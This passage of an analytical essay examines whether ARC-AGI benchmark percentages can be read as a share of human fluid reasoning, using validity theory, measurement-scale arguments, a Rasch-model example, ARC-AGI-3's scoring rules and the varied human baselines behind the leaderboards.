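# Reading a benchmark score as a share of human fluid reasoning

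## What does it mean to read a score as a share of human fluid reasoning?

AI developers and independent testers use benchmarks to measure reasoning in AI systems. A benchmark is a collection of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and its test set is the problems that count towards the published result. The result is usually a percentage, often shown beside a human score. Much of the public argument about how close machines have come to human thinking relies on these pairs of numbers.

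A typical case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on it in 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's report *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The Foundation's leaderboard also lists a "Human Panel" at 100%, a figure that the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* criticises as misleading. A reader who sees 85 next to 100 on a chart can easily conclude that the model has 85% of the human ability to reason about new problems. The same reading would now give a higher figure, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

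The share reading takes a benchmark score of X% to mean that a model has X% of human fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve novel problems by reasoning rather than by applying learned knowledge. This conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers alone. It could still be true, but showing that would take evidence for at least four separate claims.

### Who reads scores this way

Few people explicitly describe a benchmark score as a share of human fluid reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and splits that into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with 100% signifying AGI. One of the ten abilities is "On-the-Spot Reasoning", which the paper describes in nearly the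 terms psychologists use for fluid reasoning. GPT-4 gets none of the ten points for this ability and GPT-5 gets seven. The paper doesn't say that GPT-5 has 70% of an educated adult's fluid reasoning, but readers could easily infer it, and the paper does present the total scores as quantifying the gap that remains. The seven points add up results on narrower skills such as deduction, induction and planning, so they mostly reflect which skills the model showed.

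Other statements only imply that a score is a share of human fluid reasoning. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says the later test ARC-AGI-3 needs fluid rather than crystallized intelligence, then calls a model's 7.8% "terribly low" because people reliably score above 90%. The Decoder's headline on Opus 5 says the same test is designed to measure "real intelligence". The test's makers also encourage the comparison. ARC Prize's overview of the tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, states the aim of a "fair and meaningful comparison" between artificial and human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) adds that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence.

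A low score can also be misread as a share of human fluid reasoning, but it is possible to argue from one without reading it that way. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* takes the score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon, while conceding that nobody has a way to quantify intelligence. It argues that the model can't solve some problems that people find easy. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on the model having 3% of human fluid reasoning.

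One reason to doubt that a benchmark score is a share of human fluid reasoning is that the same model can score very differently on tests of that ability. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize presents all three as aimed at fluid intelligence. One model can't have three different shares of the same ability. Someone could defend the share reading by arguing that only one of the tests is the right measure, or that each test measures a different part of the ability. But in either case, the score alone wouldn't be enough to determine the share.

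### Fluid reasoning as a construct

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence in 1943. Fluid intelligence (Gf), also called fluid reasoning, depends very little on prior learning. Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the use of knowledge and procedures a person has already acquired. Vocabulary and general information are the standard examples.

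John Horn, Cattell's former student, illustrated the difference between crystallized and fluid intelligence with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, are one-legged and wear a shoe. Half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone using crystallized intelligence might apply school algebra, letting *x* be the number of one-legged patients and writing *x* + 2 · ½(100 − *x*) = 100. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra who notices that if half the two-legged people have no shoes, the shoes must average one per person, so the answer is 100. A marker who sees only "100" can't tell which of them wrote it.

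This is why psychologists treat fluid reasoning as a construct, an ability they infer from performance because nobody can observe it directly. They choose tasks where learned procedures should help little. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, one of the most widely used tests of fluid reasoning, a person picks the drawing that completes an arrangement with one missing. Number series and figure classification serve the same purpose. Such an item is a good sign of fluid reasoning only for someone who doesn't already have a procedure for solving it.

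### What a test-taker does in the ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 keeps its format but requires longer chains of reasoning. In both, each task shows the test-taker pairs of coloured grids, typically two to six. Each grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Within a task, a single hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. Examples of rules in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) include completing a pattern, letting objects drop as if under gravity, and removing everything except the largest structure.

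Suppose the rule is to keep only the largest structure. A solver might go through it like this:

1. The first input has a big red shape in the top left corner and two small blue ones. Only the red shape is left in the output. Several rules fit so far: keep red, keep whatever is in the top left, keep the largest.
2. In the second pair the surviving shape is blue and sits at the bottom. Colour and position are out.
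3. In the third pair the survivor is a long, ragged shape with more cells than its neat, square neighbours. That fits "largest" and rules out "most regular".
4. A new input appears without its output. The solver finds the largest structure and draws the complete output grid. There is no menu of answers to choose from, as there is in Raven's matrices.

Each task has a different rule. The Foundation reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. The designers try to keep learned knowledge out by using only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together and persist, or that shapes can be symmetrical. The tasks contain no words or cultural symbols.

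ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In its standard prompt, the Foundation tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The player has to work out how the game responds by trying things, guess the goal and then reach it, through a series of levels that build on one another. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it is not a percentage of games won.

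### Four inferences inside one sentence

Going from "the model scored 85%" to "it has 85% of human fluid reasoning" takes four steps, and each can be wrong even if the other three are right.

1. *From the observed score to the expected score on the task family.* The task family is all the tasks that the rules behind the test set could have produced. GPT-5.5 met a particular batch of puzzles, and the claim is that it would solve about 85% of fresh ones made in the same way. Chance alone blurs this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions 120 evaluation tasks for entries to its earlier competitions, and if a test has 120 independent tasks, a score of 85% carries a margin of about six points either way.

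2. *From the task family to unlike tasks.* Fluid reasoning is supposed to show in matrices, number series and Horn's shoe puzzle as well as in coloured grids. The Cognizant model is a useful case here. It is tiny by current standards, with 75 million parameters, and the company trained it from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, but about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. Nothing in the 76% gives a reason to expect anything from it on number series.

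3. *From performance to an ability.* Even good results on many kinds of task are still results. To say that they come from fluid reasoning is to say something about how the system gets its answers, and Horn's two solvers show that the answers may not reveal it.

4. *From an ability to an amount relative to people.* Grant that the model does reason fluidly. "85% as much as people" then says that θ(model) / θ(human) = 0.85, where θ is the amount of the ability. That needs a scale on which zero means none of the ability and equal steps mean equal amounts. It also needs a human value to divide by, and the 100% on the chart is a doubtful candidate: as explained in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it means that at least two people solved each task, which is compatible with no single person having solved them all.

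Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and a person can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones. Someone might think that GPT-5.5 would do just as well on new ARC puzzles, and even that it reasons fluidly to some degree, but still consistently deny that the last claim makes sense. Many disputes about what a score "really shows" may be between people who accept different claims on the list.

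### Validity belongs to the interpretation

The demand for separate evidence at each step comes from educational and psychological testing, where Michael Kane developed it into the argument-based approach to validity. Kane argues that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of a test's scores, not the test itself. The tester first states the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then checks how well the evidence supports each one. An ambitious interpretation needs more support than a modest one. The same ARC-AGI-2 score can therefore be good evidence that a model is better than another at grid puzzles but poor evidence about that model's share of human reasoning.

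Kane's own list also has four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* summarises as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Scoring turns an observation into a number, which is the easy part with ARC's grids because a program can check them. Generalisation corresponds to the step from the test set to the task family. Extrapolation treats the score as reflecting real-world performance, which is close to the step to unlike tasks. Implications are what someone does with the result. The share reading adds two theoretical claims, one about an ability and one about its amount. Kane's list doesn't name these claims, but under his approach whoever makes them has to support them, as with any other inference.

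Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a weak one elsewhere. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that even well-supported steps may fail to join. In his notation,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

which means that warrant for inference C₁ and warrant for inference C₂ don't by themselves give warrant for doing one after the other. The ARC case shows how easily this happens. Suppose testers establish that a model solves 85% of a family of abstract puzzles. Suppose also that psychologists have established that people who do well on abstract puzzles tend to have strong fluid reasoning. It is tempting to put the two together. But the psychologists' finding is about people, and the testers' finding is about a model, so the first result never reaches the place where the second one starts. Somebody would have to show that the link between puzzles and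 ability holds for models as well.

Reynolds also borrows a problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any set of observations fits several descriptions that differ about the next case. A model's success on ARC-AGI-2 fits "solves novel problems", "solves problems about coloured grids" and "solves grid problems resembling those it trained on" equally well. More puzzles of the same kind may never distinguish these descriptions, but a different kind of problem might do so quickly.

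Reynolds reports Freiesleben's objection that Kane's approach is insufficient because a list of inferences doesn't establish what a term like "reasoning" means when we apply it to a machine. Freiesleben wants a theory of how the ability relates to tasks, underlying processes and outside criteria. Reynolds largely avoids this objection by not inferring reasoning from scores at all. The objection seems right about the step from a score to an ability, but it makes the share reading harder to justify, since a reader would need such a theory before asking how much reasoning a score represents.

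### Two statements from ARC's makers

ARC's makers have said different things about the last step. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced in January, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible. He wrote that a system that passes it has some fluid intelligence, but that passing "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" or how close it is to human intelligence. So he accepts the step from performance to having the ability, but not the further step to how much of it a system has.

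The Foundation makes a stronger claim in the ARC-AGI-3 paper of April 2026, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer. It writes that, with human results on the same games as a baseline, "we can quantitatively measure how close an AI is to 'human-level' skill acquisition".

The two statements concern different tests. ARC-AGI-1 counts solved puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions that both people and machines take, which gives the comparison a common unit. This supports a claim of parity: a system that needs no more actions than the human baseline in games it has never seen has learned those games as efficiently, by that measure. It gives much less support for reading lower scores as shares of human ability, because the Foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions on each level. A system that takes ten times as many actions therefore gets 1% for the level, not 10%. The Decoder's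 *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned on the test's release that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale". Learning these games is also narrower than fluid reasoning, so whether the results extend to unlike tasks is still an open question.

The Foundation doesn't treat its own low scores as shares either. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at release, yet in the same paper the Foundation credits such models with non-zero fluid intelligence and writes that they "excel at reasoning". That description would be hard to reconcile with the models having half a percent of human ability.

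Chollet claimed that a rapid rise in scores on the new test would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported. Scores soon rose, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with software that let the model carry notes forward as it played. Chollet's claim requires only that higher scores go with more fluid reasoning. Someone can accept it without knowing whether Astra has a tenth of human fluid reasoning, two thirds of it, or more than most people do.

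## What is a percentage score a percentage of?

A percentage score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is the percentage of evaluation tasks that a system solves. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first test, set this rule. A grid with one wrong cell gets no credit, the same as an empty grid. On a test of 120 tasks, a score of 85% means the system solved 102.

The score therefore has a valid unit, the task. A system that solves 80 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 40. A reader can conclude that it has twice as much reasoning ability only by assuming that every task represents an equal share of that ability. But if the testers replaced those 18 failed tasks with easy ones, the score would rise from 85% to 100% with no change in the model.

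Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, find this assumption in nearly all AI benchmarks. They argue that averaging right and wrong answers amounts to adopting classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. In practice, averaging also treats all questions as equally informative about capability. They object that testers rarely state which theory they are using, but they don't claim that some other theory is always better.

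### What "half as much" requires

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types. Nominal scales only label things, like the numbers on players' shirts. Ordinal scales rank things, as the hardness scale does for minerals, without measuring how far apart they are. Interval scales have equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Ratio scales also have equal steps, but their zero means none of the attribute.

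Temperature shows why the zero matters. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2 in Celsius, 1.36 in Fahrenheit (68 to 50) and about 1.04 in kelvins (293 to 283). Only the kelvin scale starts from a true zero, so only its ratio describes the temperatures themselves. The same applies to tests. According to the textbook *Introductory Statistics*, it makes sense to say that someone who scores 30 has twice as much of an attribute as someone who scores 15 only if the scale has a true zero.

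According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens's classification puts counts on a ratio scale and raw test scores on an ordinal one. A benchmark percentage is both a count of solved tasks, which supports ratios, and a test score, which supports at best a ranking by ability. Reading it as a share of human fluid reasoning treats a ratio of task counts as a ratio of ability.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's typology to design statistical software. But the point about ratios doesn't depend on the whole typology. It requires only that "half as much" stay half as much when someone switches to an equally good set of units.

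IQ points fail this test. Test makers usually convert raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, is 15. An IQ of zero would mean a result almost seven standard deviations below average, not a complete lack of intelligence. If test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead, people with IQs of 140 and 70 would score 767 and 300. The ratio between their scores would rise from 2 to about 2.6, although their reasoning would be the same. So a model's IQ score wouldn't be a share of human intelligence either.

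The psychologist Joel Michell makes a more basic objection in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), where he argues that psychologists have assumed mental abilities are quantities without seriously testing it. He describes a quantity as an attribute whose amounts stand in ratios that real numbers can express, as lengths do (Michell, 1997). In the 2008 paper, he partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". On that definition, anyone who scores a test is measuring something, whether or not the ability is a quantity.

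An ability might be ordered without being a quantity. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, uses prisons as an example. A second prison may be more secure than a first because its wall is higher, and a third more secure than the second because its guards are better trained. The order is real, but the two steps differ in kind, so there is no answer to how many times bigger one is than the other. Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, thought intelligence was like this and denied that his scale measured it. Fluid reasoning might be like this too, since going from puzzles with one rule to puzzles with several interacting rules may take a new capacity rather than more of an old one.

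Some psychometricians reply that modern statistical models do test the assumption, because they would fit the data badly if it were false. Michell answers that test makers throw out the items that fit badly, so a good fit may only show how they chose the items. He seems right that this is a weak test. In 2012 he went further, concluding that, as far as anyone knows, no psychological attribute is a quantity, which seems premature if nobody has properly investigated. One way to investigate is to use the theory of conjoint measurement, which Shalizi describes in a review of a book by Michell. It covers pairs of variables that can only be measured together, such as a test-taker's ability and a test's difficulty. A benchmark score can be read as a share of human fluid reasoning only if such an investigation succeeds, and a high score doesn't replace it.

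### The same pair on an easy test and a hard one

Suppose Michell's doubt is mistaken and ability is a quantity. Percentages of tasks still wouldn't track it in proportion. The Rasch model, one of the simplest in modern test theory, shows why. It gives the probability *P* that a test-taker solves an item:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. The chance is 50% when they are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

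Suppose a system has ability 0 and a person has ability 1. On items of difficulty −2, the system's ability is two units above the difficulty, so it scores 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. The person's ability is three units above the difficulty, so they score 95%. The table also includes medium and hard items.

| Difficulty of items | System's score | Person's score | System's score as a share of the person's | System's odds divided by the person's |
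|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 68% | 0.37 |
| +2 | 12% | 27% | 44% | 0.37 |

The system and the person are the same in every row. The system looks almost as good as the person on the easy test and less than half as good on the hard one. Someone who could choose the difficulty could report almost any share between 37% and 100%. The person's advantage barely shows on the easy test because they already answer nearly every item correctly and have little room to score higher.

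The last column stays the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the easy items, the system's odds are about 7.4 and the person's about 20. On the hard items, they are 0.14 and 0.37. Dividing the system's odds by the person's gives 0.37 both times, because in the Rasch model the odds equal exp(ability − difficulty), and the difficulty cancels out.

The system's share of the person's ability depends on the scale we choose, and the answers don't tell us which scale to use. On the original scale, the system's ability is 0 and the person's is 1, so the share is zero. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the model predicts exactly the same results, but the abilities become 10 and 11 and the share becomes 91%. If we define the "amount" of ability as exp(ability), the share is 37%, but nothing in the answers favours that definition either.

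The 0.37 is the ratio of the two solvers' odds of success on these items. It could help predict how they would do on a harder set of the same kind. On items that separate strong from weak solvers twice as sharply, the same pair would have an odds ratio of about 0.14, and there is no reason to treat either set as the true measure of reasoning.

The Rasch model may also fit AI systems poorly. It assumes that every item separates strong from weak solvers equally well. Jo and Wilson note that without that assumption, two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. They add that AI errors often depend systematically on wording, format and settings, while measurement models built for people treat errors as random. A scale calibrated on people and machines together would have to deal with both problems.

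### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a percentage

On ARC-AGI-3, a completed level earns the squared ratio of human to AI actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that solves a level in 100 actions, against a human baseline of 10, scores 1% for that level. The plain ratio would give it 10%, and a count of solved levels would give it 100%. All three figures correctly describe the same play. On the official leaderboard, the system would get 0%, because according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation stops a system after five times the human median number of actions. This system would be cut off at about 50, before it solved the level.

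The Foundation squares the ratio because a system that needs twice as many actions as people would otherwise get 50%, which the Foundation considers too generous. Squaring lowers this to 25% and spreads out the scores of systems that are close to human efficiency. This is a reasonable choice for a leaderboard, but it can change which system ranks higher. Suppose a test has two one-level games. System A matches the human baseline in the first and fails the second, while System B finishes both with one and a half times the human number of actions. B wins by 67% to 50% under the plain ratio, but A wins by 50% to 44% after squaring.

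The score for a whole game is a weighted average of its level scores. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15, since the early levels are meant to be easy. A system that completes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions on each, finishes 60% of the levels but scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. The total score is the average over all games, so systems with very different strengths can get the same total. A system could score 10% by playing a tenth of the games as efficiently as people and getting nowhere in the rest, or by finishing every level of every game with about 3.2 times the human number of actions.

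In the 2025 trial run, which used an earlier form of the score, entries that completed more levels were not always more efficient. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists one entry that completed 12 levels in about 278,000 actions and scored 3.64%, and another that completed 5 levels in about 12,000 actions and scored 8.04%.

In April 2026 the Foundation changed two parts of the rule, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. The human baseline had been the second-best player on each level. The Foundation replaced it with the median player, or the slower of the middle two when an even number finished, because one lucky early choice could make the old baseline very hard to match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because under the old maximum a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score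 below 100% overall. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132%, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.

Changing the baseline can greatly change the score on a single level. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 14, switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median would raise the score of a system that took 20 from 25% to 49%. The Foundation puts the net effect on overall scores at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but that is as large as the best score any leading model had at the time. In March, The Decoder reported Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The April paper has Opus 4.6 ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. The new rule can't explain all of this, since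 GPT-5.4's score went down and a more lenient rule shouldn't lower any score.

The highest possible total is still 100%. The extra 15% on a level can make up for a weaker level in the same game, but it can't lift a game above 100%, so the score can't show how far a system is ahead of the baseline. ARC Prize reports that in one set-up GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the baseline and scored 98.6%. A system that merely matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%. The forum user momom2 complains that the test comes close to a yes-or-no measure because it marks down anything below human efficiency and hides anything above it. momom2 is right that the test hides efficiency above the baseline but overstates the penalty for falling below it, since a system that needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline still gets 44% for the level.

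### Chollet's definition of intelligence

ARC's makers count actions because of Chollet's 2019 theory of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In his words, "High skill is not high intelligence". For example, a chess program may play very well because its developers built in a lot of chess knowledge or let it practise on millions of games.

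The formal version averages over a chosen range of tasks. With *s* for the level of skill that counts as solving a task, it reads:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *w* · *s* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *w* is the value that the evaluator places on the task. The sum runs over every course of practice *C* that leads the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a learner that often fails gets less. Chollet defines the other terms through *H*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something:

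- *P* stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system already has before it starts. It equals (*H*(solution) − *H*(solution given the system)) / *H*(solution).
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant information that is new to the system and that it receives during practice, also as a fraction of *H*(solution).
- *GD* stands for generalization difficulty. It is the fraction of the solution still missing when someone has both the initial system and the simplest program that handles all the practice examples. If that program also works on the test, *GD* is zero and the task calls for no adaptation.

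Suppose two systems solve the same puzzle. The first starts with a tenth of the solution and learns another fifth from the examples. The puzzle's generalization difficulty for this system is 0.5, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7. The second starts with six tenths of the solution and also learns a fifth. Because it knew more to begin with, the generalization difficulty is only 0.2, and its fraction is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25. The first system's result counts almost seven times as much as evidence of intelligence, but a percentage-correct test would credit each system with one solved task.

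Percent correct includes only the skill term, scored as pass or fail, with every task weighted equally. It leaves out priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Chollet tried to control for priors and experience in ARC-AGI-1 by giving few examples per task and relying on core knowledge. This works if all test-takers begin with similar knowledge. Chollet writes that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take such a test. His definition of priors includes whatever a model learned in training before it was given the puzzle, so today's large language models seem to be the kind of system he meant to exclude. He also lists the lack of any measure of generalization difficulty among ARC's weaknesses.

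Even the full formula wouldn't make a score a share of human fluid reasoning. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, so testers could only approximate the formula's terms. The value *w* is also subjective, as Chollet says, so two evaluators who cared about different tasks could get different ratios between the same person and the same machine. He also doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one way intelligence shows itself.

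A defender of the ARC tests can reply that ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this efficiency. In 2019 Chollet suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and get feedback until it could solve them reliably, then scoring it by the amount of feedback it needed. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that proposal. Players meet each game for the first time, and the number of actions they take gives some idea of how much experience they needed. The Foundation also checks novelty in a practical way that resembles Chollet's use of program length. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

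The reply is a good one with respect to experience, because a system that solves new games in fewer actions has needed less contact with them, which a count of solved puzzles doesn't measure. But actions are only a rough stand-in for Chollet's *E*, because a player also uses actions to carry out a plan it has already worked out. Suppose a level takes at least 40 actions even for someone who knows the game. A person finishes it in 50 and a system in 60. The plain ratio is 83% and the official score is 69%. Beyond the necessary 40, however, the person used 10 actions and the system 20, so the system was half as efficient at finding out how the game works. The Foundation estimates the minimum number of actions for its games but doesn't use it in the score.

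The score also doesn't account for prior knowledge. The Foundation tries to keep systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, but it can't subtract everything else a model learned in training. If two players both finish a level in 50 actions, they get the same score, even if one knows far more about how games tend to work.

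## Which people does the human score stand for?

The human scores shown beside AI results on the ARC tests come from groups that differed in size, pay and rules. Some of these scores are averages, while others give the share of tasks that at least one or two members of a group solved. The second kind can reach 100% even if no single member comes close to solving every task.

Suppose five people try the same five tasks. Anna solves tasks 1 and 2, Ben solves 2 and 3, Carla 3 and 4, Dev 4 and 5, and Eve 5 and 1. Each scores 40%. But every task has two solvers, so a panel score that counts tasks solved by at least two people is 100%.

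### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 crowd-workers

Two people originally tried the private evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), they scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe them only as two individuals and concede that the test never had an official human baseline collected under consistent conditions.

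In *H-ARC*, a much larger study from New York University, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most workers got five randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit per task. They earned $10 whatever their results and could get a $1 bonus for solving one task picked at random and describing the solution. The workers averaged 76.2% on the 400 public training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder. An earlier study using only 40 of the training tasks found an average of 83.8%.

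The 64.2% depends on the number of attempts. The workers solved 47.8% of evaluation tasks on the first try and 60.2% within two. It also depends on how one counts the quarter of workers who didn't finish their evaluation tasks. The average falls to 55.9% if they would have failed every task they skipped, and rises to 68.9% if they would have solved them all.

Workers' scores also varied widely around the average. About 34% solved every evaluation task they tried and 17% solved none. If every worker had the same 64.2% chance of solving each of five tasks, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts raise both shares, because someone who tries fewer tasks is more likely to solve all or none of them. But even if every dropout had left after a single task, the shares would be only about 25% and 10%, so the workers must have differed a lot in ability, effort or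 both.

In its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) gave two human scores for ARC-AGI-1: 98% for a "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 64.2% for the panel's average. The labels are unreliable. According to the table, all scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% is the result after three. The 98% could be the better tester's score on the private tasks, or it could be the 97.8% of public evaluation tasks that at least one crowd-worker solved within two attempts, since the panel figure comes from public tasks according to a note under the table. Neither figure is the share of tasks that at least two people solved.

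### ARC-AGI-2: a panel at 100% and several averages

The Foundation did its own testing for ARC-AGI-2, mostly in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025. It tested 407 people individually at computers in a conference room, and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, so a person could count towards this threshold without finishing the task. As a further check, two testers later completed every evaluation task.

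The leaderboard's human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard's comment on the figure, "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it", when comparing it with its own system's 72.9%. Only about nine or ten people tried each task on average, not all 400, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A press article, Johnivan's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (2025), gave the human baseline as 60%, the average from the launch announcement. The system's 72.9% is well above that average but well below the leaderboard's 100%.

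There are other averages too. The table shows how a system that scores 53% compares with each of them.

| Human figure | What it counts | System's 53% as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two testers solved | 53% |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task, in the finished test | 71% |
| 66% | Test grids that people tried and solved, as the paper reports for the finished test | 80% |
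| 62% | All test-grid attempts in the study, including rejected candidates | 85% |
| 60% | Average in the launch announcement | 88% |
| 53% | Estimate for the leaderboard tasks, with nine testers per task | 100% |
| 48% | The same estimate, with ten testers per task | 110% |

The system solves the same tasks in every row, but its score is about half the human score, nearly equal to it or slightly above it, depending on which human baseline is used.

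The 75% is probably high because it seems to include the public training set, where the Foundation put the tasks that most people solved easily. The 60% and the 53% are harder to reconcile, because both are supposed to describe the semi-private tasks that the leaderboard uses. The 53% comes from a chart in the paper by Chollet and colleagues, from which critics read an average of about 4.8 solvers per task. The percentage depends on how many people tried each task. With ten testers it is 48%, the figure in an early version of *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*. With nine it is 53%, and with eight it would be 60%, so a difference of one tester per task could explain the whole disagreement. The two figures may also rest on different data, because the launch announcement came out in March, before testing ended in May.

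GPT-5.5's score of 85.0% is above every average in the table but below the panel score. It probably does better on these puzzles than the typical person in the study, even though its score is 15 points below the one labeled "human" on the leaderboard.

ARC Prize also claims that ARC-AGI-2 keeps "the same relative ease for humans" as its predecessor. The average scores are almost the same, at 60% and the crowd-workers' 60.2% after two attempts, but they can't show that the two tests are equally hard because they come from different people paid at different rates. The paper itself describes the new tasks as harder for people, because many of the old ones took almost no thought and all the new ones need some.

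### ARC-AGI-3: solvable games that most players didn't finish

ARC Prize reports testing 458 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3 at a centre in San Francisco, while the paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the figure as 486. Participants received roughly $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions, and nobody told them the games would be used to test AI. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on ARC Prize's rule of accepting a game only if at least two of its ten or so testers finished every level.

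The Foundation published results for each of the 25 public games. Players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. One game with a low success rate accounts for 54 of those plays, but weighting each game equally raises the average only to 45%. All ten people who tried game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The Foundation says the private games, which decide the official scores, are significantly more difficult for both people and AI.

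The 42% isn't the average human score, because players also get credit for levels they complete in games they don't finish. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels, and someone who completed eight as efficiently as the baseline would get 80% for the game. But a player who finishes slowly gets less than 100%. momom2 estimated the average human score at between 40% and 80% by reading values off the paper's charts with Claude's help. This is a rough guess, but the average is probably well below 100%.

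The baseline for each level is calculated only from people who completed that level. Since April 2026, it has been the median player rather than the second-best. Only two of 12 players finished sp80, so those two determine the baseline for its last level. The baseline for an earlier level may come from someone who never finished the game. To score 100%, a system has to complete every game at roughly the pace of the people who succeeded, although most recorded plays ended before the game was completed.

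### Four comparisons with people

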